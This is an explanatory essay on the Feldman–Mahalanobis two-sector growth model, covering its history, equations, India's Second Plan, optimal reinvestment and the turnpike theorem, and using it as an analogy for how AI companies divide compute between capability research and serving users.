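# The Feldman–Mahalanobis two-sector model as an analogy for AI compute reinvestment

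## The two planning models and the question about AI compute

The Feldman–Mahalanobis model is a theory of economic growth about how to use machines that can make other machines. A machine tool, such as a lathe, can be used to make looms or more machine tools. Making looms increases cloth production soon, while making machine tools adds no cloth for a while but lets the country build looms faster later. The Soviet planner Grigory Feldman worked out the arithmetic of this choice in 1928, and the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis did so independently in 1953.

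Companies that develop AI face a similar choice. They can use a new AI chip to answer users' questions or to help build a better AI model. Whether the planners' results apply to AI depends on how closely AI chips, and the research run on them, resemble the machines that Feldman and Mahalanobis had in mind.

Capital goods, such as machine tools, power plants and chips, are things people use to produce other things. Consumer goods are things people use directly. Investment is the part of a year's output that goes into capital goods instead of consumption. Depreciation is the capital lost each year because equipment wears out or because newer equipment makes it not worth running. The second cause matters more than usual for AI hardware. According to a Lowy Institute article, data-centre buildings and power systems stay useful for a long time, but the computing systems inside them can become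 uncompetitive within a few years even though they still work.

Compute is the calculating capacity of chips, or the amount of calculation that people do with it. Developers use compute for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the trained model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes external inference, which improves a model's performance for outside users, from internal inference, which a lab uses as part of a more complex training programme. Only external inference corresponds to consumer goods. Everything a company does to make better models, including training, experiments and internal inference, counts as capability research and corresponds to investment. A company's research share, x, is the fraction of its compute that it uses for capability research.

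The better-known trade-off between training and inference is about how to reach a given level of performance efficiently. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the fact that a developer can often reach the same performance with less training and more inference, or the reverse, and concludes that the two should get roughly equal compute. Feldman and Mahalanobis instead asked how this year's division of resources changes the amount available in later years.

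### Feldman and Marx's two departments

Feldman was an electrical engineer who worked from 1923 to 1931 at Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Commission. Its planners could learn from surveys and engineering blueprints how to speed up a particular industry. But as Spulber explains in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* (1964), they could not learn from blueprints how faster growth in one industry would affect the others or the economy as a whole. In a companion volume, *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, Spulber notes the paradox that Soviet policy makers were drawing up a long-range strategy before they had satisfactory information about their economy.

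Feldman wrote a report to Gosplan's commission for the long-term plan. In its English version, *National Income and Its Growth*, he aims to find how much the mass of the people could consume, and how fast their consumption could grow, given the structure of the economy. He began with Karl Marx, who in the second volume of *Capital* had divided production into two departments, one for producers' goods and one for consumers' goods. Feldman found this division unsuitable because Marx's first department includes both the goods that consumer industries use up to keep going, such as yarn for weavers, and the new equipment with which they expand. Only new equipment makes the economy grow. Feldman saw no sense in counting weaving in one department and spinning in the other when both may take place in the same factory.

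So he redrew the boundary. He assigned the consumer-goods sector everything an economy needs to hold consumption at its present level, from cotton plantations to the replacement of worn-out looms. The capital-goods sector kept only the production that adds to capital or replaces obsolete equipment. The consumer-goods sector could then survive by itself, because if all the machine builders stopped work, the mills could still produce the same amount of cloth, although they could not increase it. Similarly, an AI company that stopped doing research could keep serving its current model on its current chips.

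It could do so only until the chips were obsolete. Feldman found that even a country with constant consumption needs a capital-goods sector if its equipment becomes obsolete, and that the sector must be larger the faster this happens. He also acknowledged that the boundary between his two sectors existed only in the accounts and did not match how enterprises were actually divided. Similarly, a data centre that serves customers by day and runs experiments by night belongs to both sectors.

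Ellman (2018), in the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics entry *Fel’dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich*, notes Feldman's reputation as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy. However, to reach the highest growth rate quickly, Feldman wanted planners first to make full use of the capital already in the consumer-goods sector, for instance by running several shifts, second to do the same in the capital-goods sector, and third to enlarge the capital-goods sector relative to the consumer-goods sector.

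His report became the basis for a preliminary draft of the long-term plan, but according to Spechler's *Feldman, Grigory Alexandrovich*, the targets proved too optimistic to reach. Critics attacked his use of mathematics and his views on industrialisation, and he published no more economics after 1930. Accounts of his death conflict. Fonseca's *Grigorii Alexandrovich Fel'dman*, a page on a website about the history of economic thought, states that Stalin purged him and had him shot. This is almost certainly wrong, since the page gives no source and lists his dates as 1884–1958, while Stalin died in 1953. Ellman also gives 1958 and writes only that the Stalinists cut his work short. Spechler reports that he apparently spent several years in labour camps and came out in 1953, quite sick.

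### Domar, Mahalanobis and the one-sector model

Economists in both East and West forgot Feldman's model after the early 1930s. The American economist Evsey Domar heard of it from the economist Gregory Grossman and restated it in a 1957 essay. By then Domar was well known for his own growth theory, which several later writers have supposed he took from the Soviet debates. *Domar, the West and Russian economics*, a history of these exchanges, rejects that idea because Domar published his theory in 1946 and 1947 and learned about Feldman around 1952.

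The two theories look alike at first. The Harrod–Domar model, named after Domar and the British economist Roy Harrod, has a single sector whose output people can either consume or invest. Growth depends on the savings rate, s, which is the fraction of total output invested, and the output–capital ratio, β, which is the yearly output per unit of capital. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate is s × β. A country that invests 20 per cent of its output and gets 0.3 units of output a year from each unit of capital grows by 6 per cent a year. To grow faster, it has to save more or get more output from each unit of capital.

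In Feldman's economy, saving more may not raise investment. If households are willing to save 30 per cent of national income, but the machine builders can produce machines worth only 10 per cent of it, a country that cannot import machines invests 10 per cent, because a loom cannot be turned into a lathe, nor cloth into a power station. The capital already in each sector determines the split between consumption and investment, but planners can decide where new machines go. If they install 30 of every 100 new machines in the capital-goods sector and 70 in the consumer-goods sector, the reinvestment share, λ, is 0.3. This differs from the saving rate, s, because s is a fraction of all output and λ is a fraction of new capital goods only. Domar proved Feldman's main point about λ, which is that a higher λ eventually gives both a higher level of consumption and faster growth of consumption, after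 a transition in which consumers have less than they might have had.

The models also had different purposes. Harrod and Domar had capitalist economies in mind, where demand can fall short and leave factories idle. Feldman was writing for a planned economy and left demand out of his model.

India's First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1951, followed the reasoning of the one-sector model, and Mahalanobis worked with a version of that model in 1951 and 1952. But a model with one kind of output cannot help a government decide between a steelworks and a textile mill, so his short 1953 paper divided the economy into two sectors and made the allocation of new capital goods the decision. There is no sign that he knew of Feldman. His model counts time in separate years, while Domar's restatement of Feldman treats it as continuous, but Domar noted the resemblance between the two models in a footnote.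 The two-sector model, which Mahalanobis later enlarged to four sectors, supplied the framework for India's Second Plan of 1956. The government had to modify that plan two years later when foreign exchange ran short.

### Two counterparts for capital goods

Feldman would probably not have objected to applying the scheme in another setting. Spulber quotes his view that Marx's schema was "applicable to any social formation", provided the analyst adapted its form to the question. Applying it to AI is difficult because "capital goods" can mean either of two things.

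One candidate for the capital-goods sector is hardware. Chips are capital goods in the ordinary sense, but they do not make more chips. That takes chip factories, the machinery inside them, power plants and construction crews, which together form a capital-goods sector in Feldman's sense. The other candidate is research, where a company's own compute takes the place of machine tools and produces a better model, which may then help develop the next one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have stated this as their plan. A company's daily choice between using compute to serve users and using it for research fits this second candidate, though the analogy to Feldman's model is looser because a better model is not an additional machine.

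| In the planning models | If capital goods are hardware | If capital goods are research |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-goods sector | Chip factories, power plants and the firms that build and equip them | Compute at work on capability research |
| Consumer-goods sector | Data centres that serve users | Compute at work on external inference |
| Reinvestment share (λ) | Fraction of new equipment that goes into making more equipment | Fraction of new compute that goes to capability research |
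| Planner | No single one: chipmakers, power companies, AI companies and their investors | The management of an AI company |
| Consumption | AI services that people use | AI services that the company's customers use |

In the last column, λ is close to the research share x, but λ is a share of new compute, while x is a share of all the compute a company has. Feldman showed that steady growth requires planners to divide new capital between the sectors in the same proportions as existing capital, so λ and x are equal in steady growth. A company that is changing how it divides its compute can have a λ well above or below its x.

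The two readings also overlap. An Epoch AI analysis of increasing returns to AI counts research and development on chip production among the things that a trained model can produce. Under the hardware reading, compute used to design chips would belong to the capital-goods sector, even if the chip designer is an ordinary paying customer of the AI company. The company would record that customer's use as external inference.

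Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the AI companies' choice with Feldman's or Mahalanobis's model by name, but some recent work comes close. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a planner who divides investment among compute, hardware research, software research and other capital, and allocates compute among its uses. This is the same general kind of planning problem as Feldman's, with more categories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is closer to the hardware column. It treats factories, robots and data centres as a stock of capital that reproduces itself, and uses US input–output tables to calculate how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. It also finds that the present US economy has too many services and consumer goods, and too little mining and heavy manufacturing, to grow that fast, which is the kind of structural limit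 that concerned Feldman. Neither work considers the position of a single company that has to keep its customers.

### The assumptions

Feldman and Mahalanobis got clear results by leaving a good deal out. The assumptions behind the two-sector model are these:

- Nobody can move capital to the other sector after installing it. Planners choose where new machines go, and old ones stay put. Feldman's example was that a weaving loom is no help in constructing a rolling mill, and that a rolling mill cannot make cloth. Economists call such capital non-shiftable.
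- The output–capital ratio is constant in each sector (βk for capital goods, βc for consumer goods). Twice the machines make twice the goods, with neither technical progress nor diminishing returns. Feldman did compare the effects of several values, but he kept them fixed within each calculation.
- The capital-goods sector can make all the machines that it needs for its own expansion.
- Capital is the only scarce input. Feldman took labour to be available "in any quantity and composition".
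- How much people consume has no effect on how much they produce. Domar drew attention to this one: it rules out workers who do less, or obey less readily, when their living standards are poor.
- Factories run at full capacity, and there is a use for everything they make.
- The economy is closed, so the country can neither buy machines abroad nor sell goods abroad to pay for them.
- Prices do not change.
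- Equipment does not become obsolete. Feldman studied obsolescence for the case of constant consumption, then set it to zero when he let consumption grow.
- One planner fixes the reinvestment share for the whole economy and can hold to it for years, whatever consumers would have preferred.

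## How the reinvested share of machines sets growth

In the model, the way new machines are divided between the two sectors determines how much each sector's output grows the next year. Suppose a country makes new machines worth 100 rupees and its reinvestment share, λk, is 0.36. Planners install 36 rupees' worth in the capital-goods sector and 64 rupees' worth in the consumer-goods sector. If each rupee of machines in the capital-goods sector produces 0.11 rupees of new machines a year (βk = 0.11), next year's output of machines will rise by 3.96 rupees to 103.96. If each rupee of machines in the consumer-goods sector produces 0.53 rupees of consumer goods a year (βc = 0.53), next year's consumption will rise by 33.92 rupees. The values of λk, βk and βc are Mahalanobis's figures for India in the late 1950s.

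The year after, planners divide 103.96 rupees' worth of machines in the same proportions. Output of machines rises by another 3.96 per cent, to 108.08, and consumption rises by another 35.26. Only the machines given to machine builders increase the number that planners can allocate in later years.

### The equations

Bhagwati and Chakravarty (1969), in *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis*, reduce the model to two rules. Let I(t) be investment in year t, C(t) consumption, and λc the share of new machines that goes to the consumer-goods sector, so that λc = 1 − λk. Then

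I(t) − I(t−1) = λkβk × I(t−1)

C(t) − C(t−1) = λcβc × I(t−1)

The rule for investment is compound interest at the rate λkβk, so

I(t) = I(0) × (1 + λkβk)^t

Consumption does not compound on its own. Each year it rises by a fixed multiple of the previous year's investment, so its total rise over t years is λcβc times the sum I(0) + I(1) + … + I(t−1). That sum is a geometric series, which gives

C(t) = C(0) + I(0) × (λcβc/λkβk) × ((1 + λkβk)^t − 1)

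Income, Y(t), is consumption plus investment. Adding the two and writing α for the initial investment rate, I(0)/Y(0), gives Mahalanobis's equation:

Y(t) = Y(0) × {1 + α × ((λkβk + λcβc)/λkβk) × ((1 + λkβk)^t − 1)}

Time enters this equation only through the term (1 + λkβk)^t. After enough years, that term is much larger than the constants around it, and income and consumption both grow at close to λkβk, the rate at which investment grows from the start. Since technology fixes βk, the long-run growth rate depends only on the reinvestment share, λk.

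The other ratio, βc, only multiplies. If it doubled from 0.53 to 1.06, each year's addition to consumption would double too, but consumption would still end up growing at 3.96 per cent a year, because the extra cloth would not help anyone build a machine. In the same way, an AI company that learned to serve twice as many users with each chip would provide more service at every date without growing any faster in the long run. (The model leaves out the revenue from the extra users, which a real company could spend on more chips.)

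An example in Feldman's *National Income and Its Growth* shows how easy it is to confuse a higher level of consumption with faster growth. Feldman looks for the cheapest way to double the growth of consumption from 8.1 to 16.2 per cent a year. One way is to raise βc by 8.1 per cent, for instance by running more shifts, which he reckons would take extra working capital equal to only 1.62 per cent of the capital in the consumer-goods sector. Another is to enlarge the capital-goods sector, which would take new capital equal to 30 per cent of the consumer-goods sector's capital. But the extra shifts double growth for one year only. To keep growth at 16.2 per cent, factories would have to raise βc by another 8.1 per cent every year after that, and they would soon have no hours left to add. Software may be different, since engineers might go on finding ways to get more out of a chip for many years.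 But then βc would no longer be constant, and the growth would come from technical progress, which the basic model leaves out.

Raising λk always reduces the next increase in consumption, because fewer machines go to the consumer-goods sector. Bhagwati and Chakravarty state this result on the condition that βc is larger than βk, but that condition matters for total income, not consumption. Katano shows in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model* that when a machine adds more to output in the consumer-goods sector than in the capital-goods sector, a higher λk lowers income growth at first and raises it later. He thought this was the realistic case, and Mahalanobis's estimates are consistent with that.

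### Why the savings rate is an outcome

The savings rate, which sets growth in the one-sector model, here follows from where planners install new machines. Of each year's additional income, the part that consists of capital goods is

λkβk/(λkβk + λcβc)

People cannot consume machines, so in a closed economy this is also the fraction of additional income that the country saves. With the Indian figures it is 0.0396/0.3788, or 10.5 per cent. Katano shows that the average savings rate moves towards this value wherever it starts. India's started at 9.8 per cent, so it would have risen slightly. If planners had instead chosen a reinvestment share of 0.20, the country would have saved only 4.9 per cent of its additional income, and the average rate would have fallen towards that figure. This could have happened without any household becoming less thrifty, because the mills would have grown faster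 than the machine works and machines would have made up a shrinking share of output.

The one-sector formula, s × β, still gives the correct long-run growth rate. Multiplying the savings rate of 10.45 per cent by the economy's average output–capital ratio of 0.3788 gives 3.96 per cent, the same as λkβk. If βk and βc were equal, λk would be the fraction of additional income saved, and planners could consider savings alone. The further apart the two ratios are, the more misleading it is to treat λk as a savings rate. In the Indian figures, a reinvestment share of 36 per cent corresponds to a savings rate of about 10 per cent.

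Bhagwati and Chakravarty point out that Mahalanobis assumed the government could control consumption completely. The economists Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen objected that he had described only what the economy could supply and had left out what people would want to buy. Suppose households want to save 5 per cent of any additional income. Only a λk of about 0.20 is consistent with that. If planners choose 0.36, households will try to buy more cloth than the mills make, and either prices will rise or shops will run out. Katano's review of Mahalanobis's book adds equations for demand. If spending habits are fixed, they then determine how investment is allocated, so planners cannot choose the growth path.

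The objection is sound, but λk is still meaningful. Governments can change how much people consume through taxes and rationing, and the Soviet government did so by harsher means. Planners need some such power over consumption to raise λk. An AI company can ration its users through prices and usage limits, but it cannot tax them, so someone else has to pay for the chips it withholds from them.

### Feldman's index

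Mahalanobis described an economy by how it divides new machines between the two sectors, while Feldman used the division of existing capital. Feldman's index is the capital in the capital-goods sector divided by the capital in the consumer-goods sector. An index of 0.5 means that the capital-goods sector has half as much capital as the consumer-goods sector, or a third of the total.

By Feldman's rule for steady growth, the reinvestment share equals the capital-goods sector's fraction of all capital, which is index/(1 + index). The growth rate is therefore

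βk × index/(1 + index)

which is Mahalanobis's λkβk in other symbols. With a βk of 0.485, one of the values that Feldman tried, an index of 0.2 gives growth of 8.1 per cent a year and an index of 0.5 gives 16.2 per cent. The corresponding reinvestment shares are one sixth and one third, so doubling the share doubles the growth rate.

Feldman concluded from his curves that raising the index brings large gains up to a value of 1 or 2 and little after that. The gains level off mostly because the index is a ratio with no upper limit, while the capital-goods sector's share of all capital cannot exceed 100 per cent. An index of 2 already means a share of two thirds, and raising the index to 20 increases the share only to 95 per cent. At 100 per cent, the growth rate is βk, because the sector keeps all the machines it makes and cannot grow faster than it builds them.

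The index also shows when an economy is growing too fast to sustain. In another of Feldman's examples, βk is 0.94 and the mills have 4.7 times as much capital as the machine works. If every new machine goes to the mills, the mills' capital and the country's consumption rise by 20 per cent in a year. The mills then have 5.65 times as much capital as the machine works, which have not grown, so the same output of machines can no longer add 20 per cent to the mills' capital. Growth at that rate could continue only by, in Feldman's words, "using up" the capital of the machine works. For consumption to grow by 20 per cent a year indefinitely, the ratio must be 3.7, which leaves enough new machines for the machine works to grow by 20 per cent too. Similarly, an AI company that gave all its new chips to users for a year would report excellent growth in usage, but its usage figures would not show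 that it had stopped adding chips for research.

When planners change λk, the ratio of the two capital stocks takes a long time to adjust. In *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth*, Feldman considers a capital-goods sector that grows at a constant rate and a consumer-goods sector that starts out growing more slowly. Growth in the consumer-goods sector speeds up each year until the two sectors grow at the same rate, a state he called "harmonious development". Under the equations above, the gap between the present ratio and its final value halves each time investment doubles, which takes about 18 years at 3.96 per cent a year.

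When a company adds chips quickly, the share of its total compute used for research, x, moves much sooner towards the share of new compute it assigns to research. Suppose the company has 40 per cent of its compute on research and assigns 60 per cent of its new compute there. If it leaves its old chips where they are, x will reach 50 per cent by the time its total compute has doubled. If doubling takes a year, x is a reasonable guide to what the company was deciding a year or two ago. In a slow-growing economy, by comparison, the structure of the capital stock reflects decisions planners made decades earlier.

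One reinvestment share requires no such adjustment. Ghate, Gopalakrishnan and Grover (2022), in *Critiques of the Two-Sector Mahalanobis Model*, give the value of λk at which income grows at a single constant rate from the first year:

αβc/((1 − α)βk + αβc)

If old machines are as productive as new ones, this expression is the fraction of existing capital already in the capital-goods sector, so it is equivalent to Feldman's rule about dividing new capital in the same proportions as the old. With the Indian figures it comes to 0.34. Below that value, growth starts high and declines. At a λk of 0.20, for example, income growth falls from 4.4 per cent in the first year towards 2.2 per cent. At 0.36 it starts at 3.7 per cent and rises towards 4.0, so a government that considered only the first few years would prefer 0.20.

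The calculation also suggests that the Second Plan, despite its reputation, hardly changed the structure of the Indian economy. The actual share of 0.36 was only slightly above the 0.34 that would have kept the two sectors' proportions constant. This conclusion depends on rough estimates of βk and βc, so it may not be reliable.

### Mahalanobis's test of the equation

Mahalanobis thought that the model had proved itself. In Mahalanobis (1965), in *Statistical tools and techniques in perspective planning in India*, he applied the income equation to the five years of the Second Plan. He took an initial income of Rs 108.0 billion, an initial investment rate of 9.8 per cent, λk = 0.36, λc = 0.64, βk = 0.11 and βc = 0.53. The steps are:

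- λkβk is 0.0396 and λcβc is 0.3392. Their sum divided by λkβk is 9.57.
- Multiplying 9.57 by α, which is 0.098, gives 0.937.
- Five years of growth at 3.96 per cent add 21.4 per cent to investment, so the last factor is 0.214.
- The product of 0.937 and 0.214 is 0.201, so income rises by 20.1 per cent, to Rs 129.7 billion.

Actual income in 1960–61 was Rs 130.1 billion, at the same 1952–53 prices. The equation's error was 0.3 per cent for the level of income and about 2 per cent for the increase.

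The parameters in this calculation come from a row of Mahalanobis's table headed "Second plan: actual (1956-61)", and he describes them in the text as the values of the plan "as actually realised", so the calculation was not a forecast. His March 1955 draft of the plan, which aimed for growth of about 5 per cent a year, used different values. It put a third of investment into capital goods and assumed a βk of 0.20 and a βc of 0.67. With those values, the same equation and starting point give an income of about Rs 139 billion, an increase of Rs 31 billion. The actual increase was Rs 22 billion.

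Mahalanobis warned that the two sets of parameters are not strictly comparable, because the government changed many of the draft's targets and allocations. But the change in allocation explains almost none of the difference. With the actual λk of 0.36 and the draft's output–capital ratios, the model still gives about Rs 139 billion. The error came from those ratios, which were too high in both sectors and so overstated the output from each rupee of investment.

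Even as a fit after the event, the exercise tests very little of the theory. Mahalanobis reports that he calculated the output–capital ratios from technical and statistical information on hundreds of enterprises. If so, he did not just work backwards from national income, and the close fit is some evidence that the enterprise figures were sound. But five years is too short for reinvestment to have much effect. If investment had stayed at its initial Rs 10.6 billion a year, the same ratios would have given an income of Rs 128.0 billion. Compounding, which is central to the model, accounts for only Rs 1.7 billion of the result.

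He did the same for the Third Plan and estimated income of Rs 188.9 billion for 1965–66, against the planners' estimate of Rs 190.0 billion. This compares two estimates, and a war and a severe drought disrupted the economy that year. His conclusion that the model is a "fairly reliable" way to estimate future income goes well beyond this evidence.

### When the higher share overtakes

The effect of λk appears only over decades. The table below shows the results of running the equations forward from Mahalanobis's starting point for India, with reinvestment shares of 0.20 and 0.36 and everything else the same. The figures illustrate the equations and do not describe what happened in India.

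| Years from the start | Consumption at λk = 0.20 (Rs billion) | Consumption at λk = 0.36 (Rs billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| 1 | 101.9 | 101.0 |
| 5 | 120.9 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 147.0 | 140.4 |
| 20 | 208.7 | 203.9 |
| 25 | 244.9 | 246.1 |
| 30 | 285.3 | 297.4 |
| 40 | 380.5 | 435.4 |

Consumers are worse off under the higher share for 24 years. The shortfall is largest around year 14, at a little over Rs 7 billion, or about 4 per cent of consumption. After year 25, the higher share's lead in consumption widens quickly, reaching over 14 per cent by year 40.

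To find the crossing point, set the two expressions for consumption equal. Initial consumption, initial investment and βc all cancel, which leaves

(0.80/0.20) × (1.022^t − 1) = (0.64/0.36) × (1.0396^t − 1)

The crossing comes after 24.2 years. This time depends only on βk and the two reinvestment shares, not on how rich the country is or how productive its mills are. In Domar's continuous-time version, where new machines start work at once, 1.022^t becomes e^(0.022t), 1.0396^t becomes e^(0.0396t), and the crossing comes after 22.7 years.

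This is when annual consumption catches up. Consumers make up what they went without in the meantime only after about 32 years in continuous time, if a rupee of consumption counts the same whenever it comes. Higher reinvestment shares take longer to catch up. Annual consumption with a share of 0.5 overtakes that of the same 0.20 share after about 25 years, and with a share of 0.8 after about 33. With a share of 1 it never does, because no new machines go to the mills. These equations cannot settle how long a planner ought to make people wait.

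### The same arithmetic at a faster pace

In continuous time, βk appears in the crossing condition only as a multiplier of t, so a capital-goods sector that is twice as productive goes through the same sequence of events in half the time. The crossing time for 0.20 and 0.36 is 2.5/βk years. That is 22.7 years at India's βk of 0.11, and 2.5 years at a βk of 1, where the capital-goods sector makes equipment equal to its own capital every year.

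The other intervals also shrink by a factor of nine. The largest shortfall comes after about 1.4 years, and consumers have recovered all the consumption they lost after about 3.6. If the two sectors start with the same capital stocks as before, consumers still give up about 4 per cent of consumption at the worst point, but for a much shorter time. With a λk of 0.36, investment doubles in less than two years instead of more than 17.

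If compute could reproduce itself this quickly, the choice would be much less painful than it was for the planners. An Indian worker aged 45 in 1956 might reasonably have doubted that he would ever benefit from the machine works. An AI company's customers would have better service within three years than they would have had otherwise, and even fairly impatient investors might wait that long. Companies would be less tempted to neglect reinvestment, and those that did would fall behind sooner. With a βk of 1 and equal starting points, a company with a λk of 0.36 would have more than twice the yearly investment of one with 0.20 after five years.

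The result depends heavily on the assumption that new machines start work immediately. If the model instead runs in yearly steps, and this year's machines produce nothing until next year, the crossing time at a βk of 1 is 4.0 years rather than 2.5. At India's βk, the same change in timing made a difference of a year and a half in 24. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a course handout, uses a third convention in which machines start work within the period that produces them, so investment grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λkβk). For India, the growth rate is 3.96 per cent with the one-year delay, 4.04 per cent with an immediate start and 4.12 per cent under the handout's convention, so the choice matters little. At a βk of 1, the corresponding rates are 36, 43 and 56 per cent.

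The delay between making a machine and using it also sets a minimum wait. If new equipment takes a year to come into use, the higher reinvested share cannot produce more consumption after one year, however large βk is, because next year's consumption depends only on how many of this year's machines went to the consumer-goods sector. For compute, the delay includes the time to install chips, connect power and, under the research reading, finish training a model. As βk rises, these delays make up more of the wait. A company that wanted to benefit from its research sooner might then gain more by shortening these delays than by raising βk further.

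Rapid growth in a company's compute also doesn't show that βk is high. βk measures what the capital-goods sector can make with its own capital. A company whose compute doubles every year because investors pay for chips is buying the output of someone else's capital-goods sector, and could do so even if the chip factories took ten years to reproduce themselves. Under the hardware reading, βk is a property of those factories and the toolmakers and power plants that supply them. Under the research reading, it would have to measure how much research capacity a unit of research compute creates in a year, but so far there is no unit of research capacity comparable to a rupee's worth of machines.

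## How long consumers should be made to wait

The equations show how much people will consume under each reinvestment share. Choosing between two shares also requires judging how much later consumption is worth compared with earlier consumption. In the Indian example, someone has to decide whether consuming Rs 55 billion more a year after 40 years justifies consuming up to Rs 7 billion a year less during the first 24 years.

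Economists usually reduce this judgement to two numbers. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which a planner marks down consumption simply because it comes later. With a ρ of 0.03, a benefit that arrives next year counts for about 3 per cent less than the same benefit now. The other, η, describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra rupee does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. A planner with a high η is therefore reluctant to ask poor people to wait for the sake of richer successors.

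### The best reinvestment share

The planner in Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, tries to make the discounted value of all future consumption as large as possible. In an economy with one sector, the solution is a constant growth rate. Suppose people consume one rupee less today and invest it, which yields β rupees a year. The sacrifice is worthwhile if β is larger than ρ, the markdown for waiting, plus η × g, the rate at which extra consumption loses value when consumption grows at the rate g. More saving raises g, so the planner should save more until the two sides are equal, at β = ρ + ηg. The best growth rate and the best savings rate are then

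g = (β − ρ)/η

s* = g/β

For the two-sector version, Weitzman chooses the units of consumer goods so that βk and βc have the same value, β. In those units the savings rate equals the capital-goods sector's share of all capital, so s* is comparable to Mahalanobis's λk, not to the savings rate of about 10 per cent in India's national accounts. If βk and βc differ, the same reasoning gives a best long-run reinvestment share of (βk − ρ)/(ηβk). The table shows this share for ρ = 0.03.

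| Output–capital ratio in the capital-goods sector | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| βk = 0.11 (India) | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| βk = 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| βk = 1 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

India's actual share of 0.36 is the best choice for a planner with an η of 2, but only half the best share for a planner with an η of 1. Because people disagree about η, planners can use the formula to justify very different plans, and it is mainly useful for making them state their assumptions.

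Impatience matters much less when capital reproduces itself quickly. With an η of 2, raising ρ from 0.03 to 0.10 cuts the best share for India from 0.36 to 0.05, but when βk is 1, the same change cuts the best share only from 0.49 to 0.45. If compute could reproduce itself in about a year, patient and impatient owners would choose nearly the same share. They would still not reinvest everything, because extra consumption is worth less to people who will soon be much richer. As long as ρ is positive, the best share stays below 1/η however high βk is.

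### A freeze, then balanced growth

In a one-sector economy, planners can adopt the best savings rate immediately. In Feldman's economy, the existing lathes and looms fix the savings rate, so planners first have to change the ratio of lathes to looms. In 1968 the economist Sanjit Bose worked out the best way to do this, and in 1969 Partha Dasgupta studied optimal growth with non-transferable capital. Weitzman, who studied when planners can treat capital as fixed, relies on Bose's solution.

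The plan has two phases. In the first, all new capital goes to whichever sector is too small. If that is the capital-goods sector, it keeps every machine it makes, and consumption stays flat. The second phase begins when the savings rate reaches s*. Planners then reduce the reinvestment share from 1 to s*, and both sectors grow at the rate g.

In the first phase, planners send every new machine to one sector because it is worth more there than in the other. A machine's value is the value of the consumption it eventually makes possible. While the machine works are too small, a new machine is worth more there than in a mill, so sending any to the mills is wasteful. Once the two values are equal, planners can divide new machines between the sectors, and balanced growth keeps the values equal.

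The length of the first phase follows from the ratio of investment to consumption, z, which equals s/(1 − s). Consumption is constant during this phase and investment grows at the rate β, so z also grows at the rate β. It reaches its target, z*, after

(1/β) × ln[z*/z(0)] years

One of Weitzman's examples has an initial savings rate of 0.05 and a best rate of 0.30. The ratio z then has to rise about eightfold, from 0.053 to 0.429, which takes 2.1/β years. That is 19 years at India's βk of 0.11, 8.4 years at a β of 0.25, and 2.1 years at a β of 1.

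The freeze is milder for consumers than it sounds, because at a β of 0.25 and a savings rate of 0.05, consumption would otherwise have grown by only 1.25 per cent a year. When the freeze ends after 8.4 years, consumption is 10 per cent below the level it would have reached without the freeze. It then grows by 7.5 per cent a year, passing that level about 10 years after the freeze began and making up the accumulated loss after about 14. By year 20 it is 86 per cent above that level.

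These figures hold only if machines never wear out. If the mills lost 10 per cent of their equipment each year and received no replacements, consumption would fall by more than half over the 8.4 years. An AI company that stopped buying chips to serve its users would likewise lose capacity to serve them as its existing chips wore out.

But the company could finish the first phase much sooner if it bought chips from outside. Suppose it starts with 5 per cent of its compute on research, wants 30 per cent, and doubles its total compute every year. If all the new chips go to research, it reaches 30 per cent in a little over five months.

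Planners can also start with too many machine works. They should then send all new machines to the mills. Consumption rises by the same amount each year until the proportions are right. Lowering the savings rate from 0.50 to 0.30 takes 1.3/β years. Weitzman considers this case less relevant historically, because leaders who take power in a revolution typically want faster growth than the old regime did.

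### The turnpike and the last exit

Weitzman's planner has no final date, so balanced growth continues forever. A final date changes the best plan, because a machine that makes machines is useless if nobody will have time to use what it makes. *Toy problem*, an online post, gives a minimal version in which a person spends each of N days either adding one unit of production capacity or using the existing capacity to produce something useful. The best plan is to build first and produce afterwards. With T days of building, total output is T × (N − T), which is largest when T is half of N. Over 30 days, 15 days of building and 15 of production yield 225 units.

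In Feldman's model, the switch comes a fixed number of years before the plan ends. Suppose a planner maximizes total consumption up to a final date, with no discounting and an η of zero. A machine installed in a mill with T years left makes βc × T worth of goods. A machine installed in the machine works makes βk × T new machines, which can go to the mills and work for T/2 years on average, producing βk × βc × T²/2 worth of goods. The second amount is larger when T is more than 2/βk, so all new machines should go to the machine works until 2/βk years before the end, and to the mills after that. This final stage lasts 18 years at India's βk and two years at a βk of 1, whether the plan covers 30 years or 300.

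This pattern is an example of the turnpike theorem, which the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors named after the American toll road. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) recounts how they compared the fastest steady growth to "a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". A driver may do best to avoid the turnpike on a short trip, but on a long one it is worth going out of the way to reach it and staying on it until near the destination. Similarly, a country with a long enough plan should spend most of the time near the mix of industries that gives the fastest balanced growth, even if it starts with a different mix and wants a different one at the end.

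Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version of the turnpike property for a standard class of control problems. The best path's distance from the steady state shrinks exponentially with both time from the start and time left until the end, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the plan. A longer plan therefore adds time near the steady state and hardly changes the two ends. Their proof does not cover Feldman's equations, but the final stage of 2/βk years also stays the same length however long the plan is. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace early observations of the phenomenon to John von Neumann in 1938 and Frank Ramsey in 1928, the year of Feldman's report.

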